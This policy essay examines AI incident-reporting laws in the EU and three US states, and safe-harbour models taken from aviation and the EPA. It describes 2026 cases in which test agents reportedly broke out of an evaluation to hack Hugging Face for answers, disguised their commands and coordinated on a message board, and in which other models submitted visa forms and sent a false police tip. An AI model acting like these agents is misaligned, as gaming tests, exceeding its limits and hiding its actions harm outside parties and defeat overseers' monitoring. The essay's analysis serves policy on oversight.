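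The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which quotes this duty, adds that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

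Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers send incident reports directly to the attorney general, who alone can sue them for a penalty. New York's office has to consider passing reports to the attorney general, and California's may do so. This matters because all three states also penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety plan, with the same maximum fines as for failing to report. A candid report could be the best evidence of that failure. The company would then risk as large a fine by reporting as by staying silent, and it would be fined for silence only if someone found out.

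The state fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million, so if one hidden incident in ten comes to light, a developer would pay at most $100,000 on average for each incident it hides. At the same odds, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €60 million on average in the EU, where its maximum fine would be €600 million. The state penalties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

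A state report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can choose to send an amended report later. This largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about deadlines that assume a finished analysis, but it also means a company can comply without handing over logs or explaining the cause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets New York's office write rules that require more, including information from after the incident.

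State officials must review the reports they receive, but the incident provisions don't require anyone to investigate, and they give officials no right to see the underlying records. EU officials, however, have been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks since August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

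Under the state laws, lessons from incidents will be shared slowly. Each state will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. An incident reported to Illinois in early 2027 might not appear in the state's summary for almost two years. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

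### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as many agents, some of which left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

The California broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion without help, and that OpenAI realised only days later that the attack had come from its own test. On July 16 Hugging Face announced in a blog post that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Hochberg writes that OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after this announcement. OpenAI thus learned from the victim what its agents had done, even though it ran them and kept their logs. If the victim had been a small business with weak security, OpenAI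 might have found out much later.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack on July 21 (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Three days later, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Fortune, 2026), neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On August 26, OpenAI published the 38-page technical report it had promised. *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (MLex, 2026) notes that the security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, while METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated as third parties.

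METR and Redwood Research examined what the agents did and how they worked together. They found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board inside OpenAI and about 700 joined the attack. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents disguised some of their commands. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its own monitors.

Other developers can also learn from the inquiries that agents may be especially likely to look for a way around a task that looks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI has since changed its scoring so that models also earn credit for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

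No US authority ordered OpenAI to publish a report or cooperate with outside investigators; it chose to do both. GovAI says that such voluntary investigations found concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

California's law had been in force for six months, and OpenAI is based there. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident is easy to rule out, because although the agents broke into a company's computers, there was no sign that anyone had died or been hurt, or that the damage was close to $1 billion.

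It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. It might, because some agents tried to disguise what they were doing and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit. But the agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check their transcripts, so a lawyer could argue that they were trying to deceive the scorer and not their developer. The incident would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an attack on a company by 700 agents acting without instructions does so. OpenAI did not publish its own detailed account until 16 days after the hearing.

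The laws in New York and Illinois would probably not have made a difference, since they use the same definition. Most other American disclosure rules probably would not have either. Merken and Scarcella explain that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. An alarming break-in may not be material. State data breach laws apply only if certain kinds of personal information have been exposed.

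OpenAI notified the EU authorities, which suggests that a lower threshold can prompt a report that California's law did not. But GovAI points out that EU law does not require an independent investigation of such an incident, and that developers need not routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

A second OpenAI case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company reported an incident without undue delay. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the company had filed a report but would not say on what date.

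OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but the July incident changed what the company asked for. On August 22 it urged California's lawmakers to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to a blog post by Goryachev. That extension alone might not have made the Hugging Face incident reportable. SB 53 already covers incidents that arise from a developer's internal use of a model, and this one fell outside the law mainly because of its level of harm.

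### Anthropic's disclosures

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. Merken and Scarcella report that some Claude models had broken into three companies' systems while taking security tests. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases, including one in which a model had submitted visa forms to the State Department and one in which another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

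The false tip involved two delays that people often conflate, one in detecting the incident and one in reporting it. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the incident, and it then took between a few days and two weeks to tell them.

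A stricter deadline would therefore have achieved little. Even if the law had required Anthropic to report within 24 hours of finding the tip, the police would not have heard about it for about two months. Weekly checks of its agents' logs would have shortened that delay considerably, but a reporting deadline gives a company no reason to make them. It may even give a company a small reason not to, because the deadline starts only once the company finds something to report.

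A developer that detects an incident late also loses a chance to prevent a repeat. Anthropic's model submitted visa forms in May and again in August. If staff had caught the May submissions at the time, they could have fixed the test before August.

Neither the forms nor the tip comes close to meeting the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, and no one has reported that the models were deceiving Anthropic. These cases also seem too minor to meet the EU's definition, although a false lead in a murder investigation could in principle do serious harm. Anthropic appears to have disclosed them without a clear legal duty to do so.

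This is better evidence of voluntary candour than OpenAI's disclosure, which came after the victim had gone public. But Anthropic made its disclosures only a few months after the Hugging Face incident, when lawmakers were debating stricter controls and outside researchers were looking for other cases. A company in that position may reasonably decide to disclose first, and it's hard to know whether Anthropic would have done the same under less scrutiny.

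The incident provisions in California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to tell the people or organisations its model has affected. The police in Philadelphia needed to know that the tip was false more than any state regulator did. Even if the tip had qualified as a critical safety incident, Anthropic could have met its duty in California by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, and the police might have gone on treating the tip as real.

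### The federal guidance

The federal government responded quickly to the October disclosures. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, then at its first formal meeting assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance.

According to Hoefer, the guidance classes an event as a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or the information on it is the target, and as a control incident when the AI system is the source of the trouble. The Hugging Face break-in was both, because OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits and Hugging Face's systems were attacked. The visa form case was only a control incident, because nobody hacked anything.

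An agent's actions don't count as a control incident if an outsider's manipulation was the primary cause. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a web page that an agent then reads and follows. In that case, the developer needs to fix an agent that is too easy to trick, whereas the agent in the visa case ignored its limits without any encouragement. The Super Intelligence Force takes a wider view than the guidance and wants reports of both kinds, along with other breaches and hacks.

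Under the guidance, an event counts as a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If the model in the visa case had tried to submit a real form and a firewall had blocked it, that would have been a near miss. The developer could have learned the same thing about its model without the form reaching the State Department.

Under the guidance, developers should also preserve records, reconstruct what their agents did and keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, so that investigators have the evidence they need. Such logs look sensible after agents at OpenAI tried to disguise their commands. Developers should then analyse the root cause, write up what happened and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. They can report incidents and near misses to all three agencies through voluntary channels.

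This goes well beyond the short statement that state law requires. Most of the events of 2026 would count as control incidents, because the definition does not require harm to outsiders. But developers face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, so it mostly helps companies that already want to report.

The states could give the October guidance more force. All three let a developer meet its state duty by following a federal standard instead, and that standard can be a guidance document if state officials find it at least roughly as strict as their own rules. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would break state law. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. Officials might well decide that the October guidance is not strict enough, since it imposes no duty to report.

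### Where to set the threshold

In GovAI's brief, Zaheed Kara calls for reporting duties to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad duties make serious cases harder to spot and discourage early warnings. It also argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things.

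The events of 2026 support Kara's main point. The Hugging Face break-in was an unusually clear warning, but it did not meet California's reporting threshold. Voluntary disclosure did not reliably fill the gap. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified more incidents that allegedly involve agents linked to OpenAI.

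Whether the Forum's concern about volume applies depends on how legislators write the duty to report. The Hugging Face incident alone would have produced hundreds of reports under a law that required one for every agent that broke its limits, but only one under a law that required one per event. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records and reported break-ins at three companies. A duty to report whenever an agent acts on an outsider's live systems without permission would have covered all of these cases and produced few enough reports for officials to read easily.

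Such a duty would be broad in that it would apply even if nobody got hurt. But it would also be precise, as the Forum recommends, so that companies could apply it consistently. California's deception clause is narrower but much vaguer, since a company has to judge whether an event shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

Near misses inside a company are harder to define. An agent's safeguards may block thousands of its attempted actions a day, most of them probably harmless mistakes. If every blocked action were reportable, officials would receive more reports than they could read. They could instead ask for a regular summary of near misses, as the three states already ask large developers for quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Officials would learn whether near misses were becoming more common, and could ask for details about the worst ones.

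It is less clear whether a broader duty would make companies less willing to volunteer information. OpenAI's voluntary report was 38 pages long, and SB 53 would have required only a brief statement. If a legal duty had led OpenAI's lawyers to send only that statement, the public might have learned less. But a company can send a short mandatory notice and publish a long report later, and the attention that followed the July attack would have pushed OpenAI to publish one anyway.

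A bigger danger is that companies would search their records less thoroughly. Anthropic's search was voluntary. Under a broad duty, a company would also have to report each case it found to the authorities, so it might prefer not to search. Developers may stop testing for the same reason when reporting becomes too burdensome, and a duty to look can help in both cases. Kara proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve. That would stop a company from deleting its logs early, but someone would still have to read them.

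Kara also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. This might have saved several days in July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI. A label that agents carry when they visit other computers could help, but developers would have to make it hard to remove, since an agent that disguises its commands might also remove its label.

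The case for independent investigations is fairly strong for an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The public had reason to trust METR and Redwood Research's findings more than OpenAI's own account, but the two groups could investigate only because OpenAI cooperated. A company with more to hide could have refused. Sending outside investigators to examine 20 incomplete visa applications would make little sense, so legislators would need a second, higher threshold for investigations. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues describe deciding which incidents deserve the most attention as one of the main choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

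Officials will also need enough staff to act on the reports they receive. A lower reporting threshold would make any shortage worse. Kara wants developers to submit plans for fixing the failures they report, and officials to check that developers carry them out. Someone in government would have to understand the plans well enough to tell a real fix from a superficial one.

Kara's brief also recommends trying safe harbours, which are legal promises that a good-faith report will bring no penalty or a smaller one. These matter more when the threshold for reporting is lower, because a company that has to report near misses gives officials evidence against itself in cases where nobody was hurt and nobody outside the company would have complained.

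## Protection from punishment in exchange for candid reports

Governments have offered safe harbours to pilots, air traffic controllers and polluting companies for decades, and in December 2026 the White House told federal agencies to look for ways to protect companies that report cyber threats. The term covers several kinds of protection, so how much a safe harbour would help with AI depends on what the government promises.

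### What a safe harbour can promise

Suppose again that a developer's AI agent deletes a supplier's files. The developer finds the deletion in its logs and reports it to a federal regulator.

If the developer has immunity, the regulator can't fine it for the deletion, even if the supplier later comes forward with the same facts. If the developer has only confidentiality, the regulator can't pass the report to the supplier, the press or competitors, but can still use it to fine the developer. The law could also ban using the report as evidence. The regulator could then fine the developer only if it proved the deletion some other way, perhaps from the supplier's backups.

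A narrow ban on using the report as evidence would still let an official read it, learn which server the agent was running on, and order the developer to hand over that server's logs. A wider ban also covers derivative use, which means using evidence that officials found by following up the report. The difference matters a lot to an AI developer because its logs are usually stronger evidence than its report. But a wide ban can also ruin a legitimate case, because officials who have read the report may struggle to show that they would have found the logs without it.

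Even if the regulator waives its own fines, a prosecutor could still charge the developer, a state attorney general could seek a penalty under state law, and the supplier could sue. Stopping a private lawsuit generally takes a statute. For air crashes, Congress has provided a more limited protection by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can still sue the airline, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

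The state laws on frontier AI offer much less protection. They exempt incident reports from public records requests, but they don't stop state officials from using a report against the developer that sent it.

A safe harbour can protect the company, the people who work there, or both. The company's immunity does little to protect an engineer who set up an AI agent carelessly if the company can still fire the engineer for admitting the mistake.

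Most safe harbours set a deadline for reporting, because otherwise a company could stay silent until an investigation began and only then report. If the deadline runs from the day of the event, a company that finds the problem too late has lost its protection and has little reason to report it. If it runs from the day of discovery, the company can still come forward, but the deadline gives it no reason to look for problems promptly.

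Governments also exclude some conduct from protection, usually crimes, deliberate violations, repeat offences and serious harm. These exclusions keep the worst offenders from escaping punishment, but vague exclusions make the protection less valuable, because a company may not learn whether it qualifies until after it has confessed.

### Near misses in the air

The earliest well-known test of these ideas involved near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass dangerously close to each other. Pilots had good reason not to report them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences if a report showed that they had broken a rule. For a study in 1968, the agency promised not to punish people who reported. It received 2,230 reports for that year and judged 1,128 of them hazardous.

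The FAA kept the immunity in place until the end of 1971, and reports fell sharply once it ended. As late as 1987, with far more air traffic, the agency counted only slightly more than 1,000 reports for the year.

Reporting rose when the FAA offered immunity and fell when the FAA withdrew it, which is fairly good evidence that immunity matters. But the agency also publicised its study in 1968, which would have brought in some reports by itself, and pilots may have lost interest by 1972.

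The next programme followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The plane descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

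The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has done this since April 1976.

A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a form with a strip that carries the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone to ask what happened. They then stamp the strip with the date and send it back to the pilot, and NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. If the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way and opens a case, the pilot can show the strip to prove that the report was filed. The FAA can still put a violation on the pilot's record, but it imposes no fine or suspension.

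The pilot qualifies for protection only if the report reaches NASA within 10 days and the mistake was inadvertent. The mistake must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. FAA regulations also forbid the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except for those about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

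Pilots who report a mistake get confidentiality, a ban on using the report against them and a waiver of the penalty. Each protects against something the others don't. Without the waiver, for example, a pilot would still fear being penalized if the FAA heard about the mistake from a controller. None of the three stops an injured passenger from suing.

NASA was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic. We can't attribute that number to the waiver alone, since air traffic has grown enormously since 1976 and pilots can now file online.

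Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked in Danish air traffic control, described the change in *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control*. Controllers rarely reported their mistakes because reports could lead to prosecution and journalists could obtain them. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained this on national television, and in 2001 parliament changed the law.

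Under the new law, a controller who reports an event within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. Officials who reveal a reporter's identity can be punished, as can controllers who fail to report.

Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the change. It received 20 in the first 24 hours of the new system and 980 in the first year.

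The 65-fold rise in Danish aviation reports in 2001 did not reflect a matching rise in danger, so the old figure of 15 must have left out nearly all safety problems. But parliament introduced immunity, confidentiality and a penalty for not reporting at the same time, and Nørbjerg's figures cannot separate their effects. People who cite Denmark as proof that regulators should simply stop punishing companies tend to overlook the penalty for not reporting.

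A rise in reports doesn't show that flying became safer. NASA warns that the reports it collects can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but better engines, radar and collision warning systems also contributed. Reports make flying safer only if someone uses them to change a procedure or a piece of equipment.

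These results are hard to apply to AI for another reason. The FAA and Denmark protected individuals who had made honest mistakes, often at some risk to their own lives. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take, but much of what a frontier developer stands to lose by reporting is outside any regulator's control.

### Companies that confess to the EPA

Under its Audit Policy, the EPA has offered smaller fines since 1995 to companies that find and disclose their own violations. The agency divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the law and an additional amount meant as punishment. The company can avoid all of the additional amount if it found the violation through regular audits or a similar system, or 75 percent of it if it found the violation some other way.

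For example, suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off a required filter and would normally have to repay that amount plus a $500,000 penalty. If it finds the problem in an audit and reports it, it pays $200,000 instead of $700,000. If it finds the problem by chance and reports it, it pays $325,000. In both cases it repays the $200,000 it saved, so it doesn't profit from breaking the law.

Under the EPA's 2000 version of the policy, the company has to report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally fix it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. It gets nothing if the government or a private plaintiff had already found the violation or was about to, if the violation caused serious harm, or if the company had committed much the same violation at that site within three years. The EPA also won't recommend that prosecutors charge a company that qualifies, though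 individual managers can still face charges.

| | NASA's reporting system | Denmark's 2001 law | EPA Audit Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Pilots and other aviation workers | Air traffic controllers | Companies |
| What they avoid | FAA fines and licence suspensions | Prosecution and discipline | All or 75 percent of the punitive part of a fine |
| Deadline | 10 days | 72 hours | 21 days from discovery |
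| Main exclusions | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, incompetence, a violation in the past five years | Accidents, sabotage, substance abuse | Serious harm, repeat violations, violations that others found first |
| Penalty for silence | None specific to the system | Yes | Ordinary fines for the violation, if the EPA finds it |

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. That count alone doesn't show whether they would have made these disclosures without the discount.

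In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examine why some facilities disclosed violations under the policy and others did not. They found that a facility was more likely to disclose if it had recently been through an inspection or another enforcement measure. It was also more likely to disclose if it had immunity from prosecution for the violations it reported.

The formula from the earlier example of a developer with a possible fault shows why the two can work better together. The developer loses 30 if it reports the fault, and pays a fine of 100 if it hides the fault and officials find out. Suppose federal penalties make up 12 of the 30. A safe harbour removes those penalties, so the developer now loses 18 by reporting.

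If only one hidden fault in ten comes to light, hiding a fault costs the developer 10 on average, so it still hides the fault even when a lower penalty reduces the cost of reporting to 18. If officials instead leave the penalties alone and double their inspections, so that two hidden faults in ten come to light, hiding costs 20 but reporting costs 30, and the developer still hides the fault. It reports only if the government both lowers the penalty for reported faults and doubles inspections, because reporting then costs 18 and hiding costs 20. It also still has a reason to test, since testing leaves it better off by 1.4.

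In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Short and Toffel also found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. The EPA meanwhile shifted its inspections away from them. The findings on company behavior are stronger evidence than a count of reports because they measure what companies did after reporting. But companies choose whether to disclose, and the ones that do may already be planning to clean up. Comparing them with similar companies reduces this problem but does not entirely remove it.

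Their 2010 article *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* is less encouraging about the worst companies. It follows American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examines which kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

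What companies disclose matters as much as how often they disclose. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the agency found by its usual methods. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions.

This could mean that companies hid their serious violations, or that careful companies mostly have minor ones. Neither is reassuring for AI. A safe harbour that brought in hundreds of reports about late forms but few about dangerous models would still look successful in an agency's annual statistics.

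### From a warning to a safe harbour

On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on government websites, the Trump White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI developers report and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026), citing Axios, reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

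The task force's leaders also warned companies that late notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15.

Short and Toffel's results give some reason to doubt this approach. They found that close surveillance helped and that explicit threats tended to make companies' commitments less sincere. In October, developers faced an explicit threat but no new inspections, and they received no assurance about how a company that confessed would be treated.

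The administration's emphasis had changed by November. On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage companies to disclose attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post from the software company Emergent, says officials advised agencies to limit companies' liability for the next 12 months because the agencies' existing standards for taking action might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on sharing.

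Reuters described only a discussion of options, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stresses that it reported no adopted rule or new legal protection. Emergent isn't a strong source by itself, but its account of the advice closely resembles what the White House did three weeks later.

On December 7, the White House sent agencies a memorandum instructing them to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). After that review, agencies were to take any lawful and necessary steps to encourage companies to share information voluntarily with the government and with each other.

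The memo gives agencies 12 months for this effort. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that it covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that agencies are expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that comes with reporting. Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report and strengthen their defences.

The memo does not itself grant immunity. The agencies had not yet written the protections, so a company that reported an incident the day after the memo would have had to rely on the goodwill of whichever agency received the report.

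### Whether the protection reaches AI developers

News reports disagree about whom the administration wants to protect. Emergent and the French technology site LeMagIT both name AI companies. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. On that reading, OpenAI would have been a main beneficiary if its agents had broken into Hugging Face under the new policy.

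The Reuters report says the task force discussed legal protection for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks, energy companies and emergency services. This suggests the protection was meant for victims of attacks rather than for AI developers. Emil Michael's work on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents was a separate item.

The December statements also fit this reading better. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, called the memo a message to the owners and operators of "critical infrastructure and other sectors", as quoted in The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (2026). The instruction that Geller quotes concerns cybersecurity and doesn't single out companies that build AI.

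The memo therefore seems to be aimed mainly at companies that are attacked, including by AI. It may still help AI developers in some cases. A developer is also a victim if someone steals its model weights, and "other sectors" is broad enough to include AI developers. An agency could also decide to protect a developer that reported an attack by its own agents, because the published descriptions don't exclude this. But a developer would take a considerable risk by assuming it had this protection before an agency confirmed it in writing.

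Control incidents that don't involve a cyberattack, such as the one involving Anthropic's visa forms, fit the memo's purpose less well because they are hard to describe as cybersecurity threats.

The memo is about voluntary sharing, but if developers must report incidents as a matter of national security, as the October demand says, their reports aren't obviously voluntary. They may well be legally voluntary, since the task force's statement was not a law. Agencies could settle the question by stating that a report counts as voluntary unless a statute or regulation requires it. That would still leave out the most serious incidents in California, where the law requires a report. A developer would then get better treatment for reporting a minor incident than for reporting a major one.

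Congress had already given companies a different kind of protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets them exchange technical details of cyber threats and defences with each other and with the government. The act shields them from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over specified monitoring and sharing. It also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws, as The Express Tribune explains.

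The 2015 Act protects a company from being sued for sharing details of an attack, but not necessarily from the consequences of the attack itself. Hugging Face could tell other platforms how OpenAI's agents got in, and the Act would protect it from a lawsuit for doing so. If customers had lost data in the break-in, they could still have sued Hugging Face for poor security.

Congress set the Act to expire on December 11, 2026, in a law approved on September 2, according to EconoTimes. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in early November, 35 industry groups urged Congress to extend the Act. Congress had not extended it when the White House issued its memo four days before the deadline.

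The News International describes the memo as a temporary fix in case the Act expires. It could only be a partial fix, because the president can tell federal agencies to be lenient but can't stop a customer from suing or a state attorney general from enforcing state law. The memo would do little to replace the Act for a company whose lawyers worry mainly about private lawsuits.

### Who pays for the promise

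Suppose the agent that deleted the supplier's files caused $2 million in damage. If reporting the incident gave the developer immunity from private lawsuits, the supplier would bear the whole loss despite having done nothing wrong. This is the main reason to limit immunity to government penalties. The supplier doesn't receive the money from a fine, so it loses little if the government waives one.

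Developers are reluctant to report partly because they could be sued. Lawmakers can reduce this reluctance without abolishing anyone's right to compensation by limiting the use of reports in court while leaving the underlying facts available as evidence. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for hospitals. It keeps the analyses of errors that hospitals prepare for designated safety organisations out of most court cases, but an injured patient can still use the ordinary medical records.

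This would work less well for AI unless the law also made developers tell the people affected. A patient usually knows that an operation went wrong, but a supplier whose files disappeared may not know that an AI agent deleted them, and so wouldn't know to ask a court for the logs. Legislators could make notifying the victim a condition of protection, though the developer would then lose some of the benefit of confidentiality.

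The EPA's policy also allows private claims, since it waives only what the agency itself would have collected. A Senate bill on telecommunications security would go further, limiting both the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to take action against them. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the bill dangerous at a time when AI is exposing new security flaws at an alarming rate. The bill is separate from the December memo, and EPIC's objection applies much less to an agency that waives only its own fines.

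Another worry is that people report to gain immunity, but a self-interested report can still be useful if it is true and adds something. Some pilots certainly do report for this reason. In the 1980s the FAA installed computers that flagged aircraft flying too close together, and Michal Tamuz found in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) that reports to NASA went up. A pilot who suspected that a computer had recorded a mistake had a new reason to want a receipt proving that he or she had reported it. NASA still learned from these reports what the pilot had been thinking, which the computer could not record.

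The danger is greater with companies. In the US, for example, the FAA lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing their own violations and fixing them. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor then let it keep flying these planes for another eight days, on 1,451 flights. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and Congress held hearings in 2008. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

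Southwest's disclosure gave the FAA the information it needed to ground the planes, but nobody acted on it. A safe harbour should therefore protect a developer only if it stops the dangerous activity at once and proves later that it has fixed the cause. Someone other than the official who received the disclosure should check this, since that official may have grown too close to the company.

Officials can also refuse protection when someone else has already found the problem. The EPA does this, while the FAA will waive a pilot's penalty even if it has already heard about the mistake from a controller. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so OpenAI might have received no protection under the EPA's approach. That would have removed a reason for OpenAI to come forward when only OpenAI knew whose agents they were, though it would seem fair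 as a punishment for being slow. A smaller reduction in the penalty for late reports would preserve some of that incentive.

With its false murder tip, Anthropic would have met the EPA's 21-day limit, which runs from discovery, but missed a 10-day limit that ran from the event by about two months. The EPA's version seems better for AI because we want developers to search old logs and report what they find. It would have to come with a duty to check logs regularly.

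People who think AI companies already face too little legal pressure will see any leniency as a step backwards. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants to change the law so that companies are liable for the conduct of their AI systems and for catastrophic risks.

Immunity can weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on better controls that would reduce the chance of an incident from 20 percent to 10 percent. If each reported incident brings a fine of $15 million, the controls save an average of $1.5 million in fines and are worth buying. If the developer can escape the whole fine by reporting, the controls are worth buying only if an incident costs it more than $10 million in other ways, such as lost customers.

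Kaplow and Shavell's discounted fine avoids this problem, because a company that reports still has to pay. The EPA does something similar but rougher when it takes back what a company saved by breaking the law. The EPA's approach works better when a developer has left out a filter than when an agent has gone rogue, because it is hard to estimate how much a developer saved by not preventing something it didn't foresee.

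Excluding deliberate and reckless conduct from protection also helps. A developer whose agent finds an unexpected way out of a test is a good candidate for leniency. But immunity for a company that releases a model after its own staff warn that the safeguards don't work would reward the kind of behaviour that oversight is supposed to prevent. Many cases will fall in between, for example if engineers had seen agents leave a practice site once before and decided it probably wouldn't happen again.

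The administration doesn't appear to want a general liability waiver. The memo leaves companies responsible for repairs, and four days earlier the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted controls on agents, independent testing and real-time monitoring of a system's effects. A developer deciding whether to report an incident in December 2026 therefore had to consider that one part of the government was looking for ways to reduce developers' liability while another was explaining how it would judge whether their controls had been good enough.

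## Sharing safety findings between competing developers

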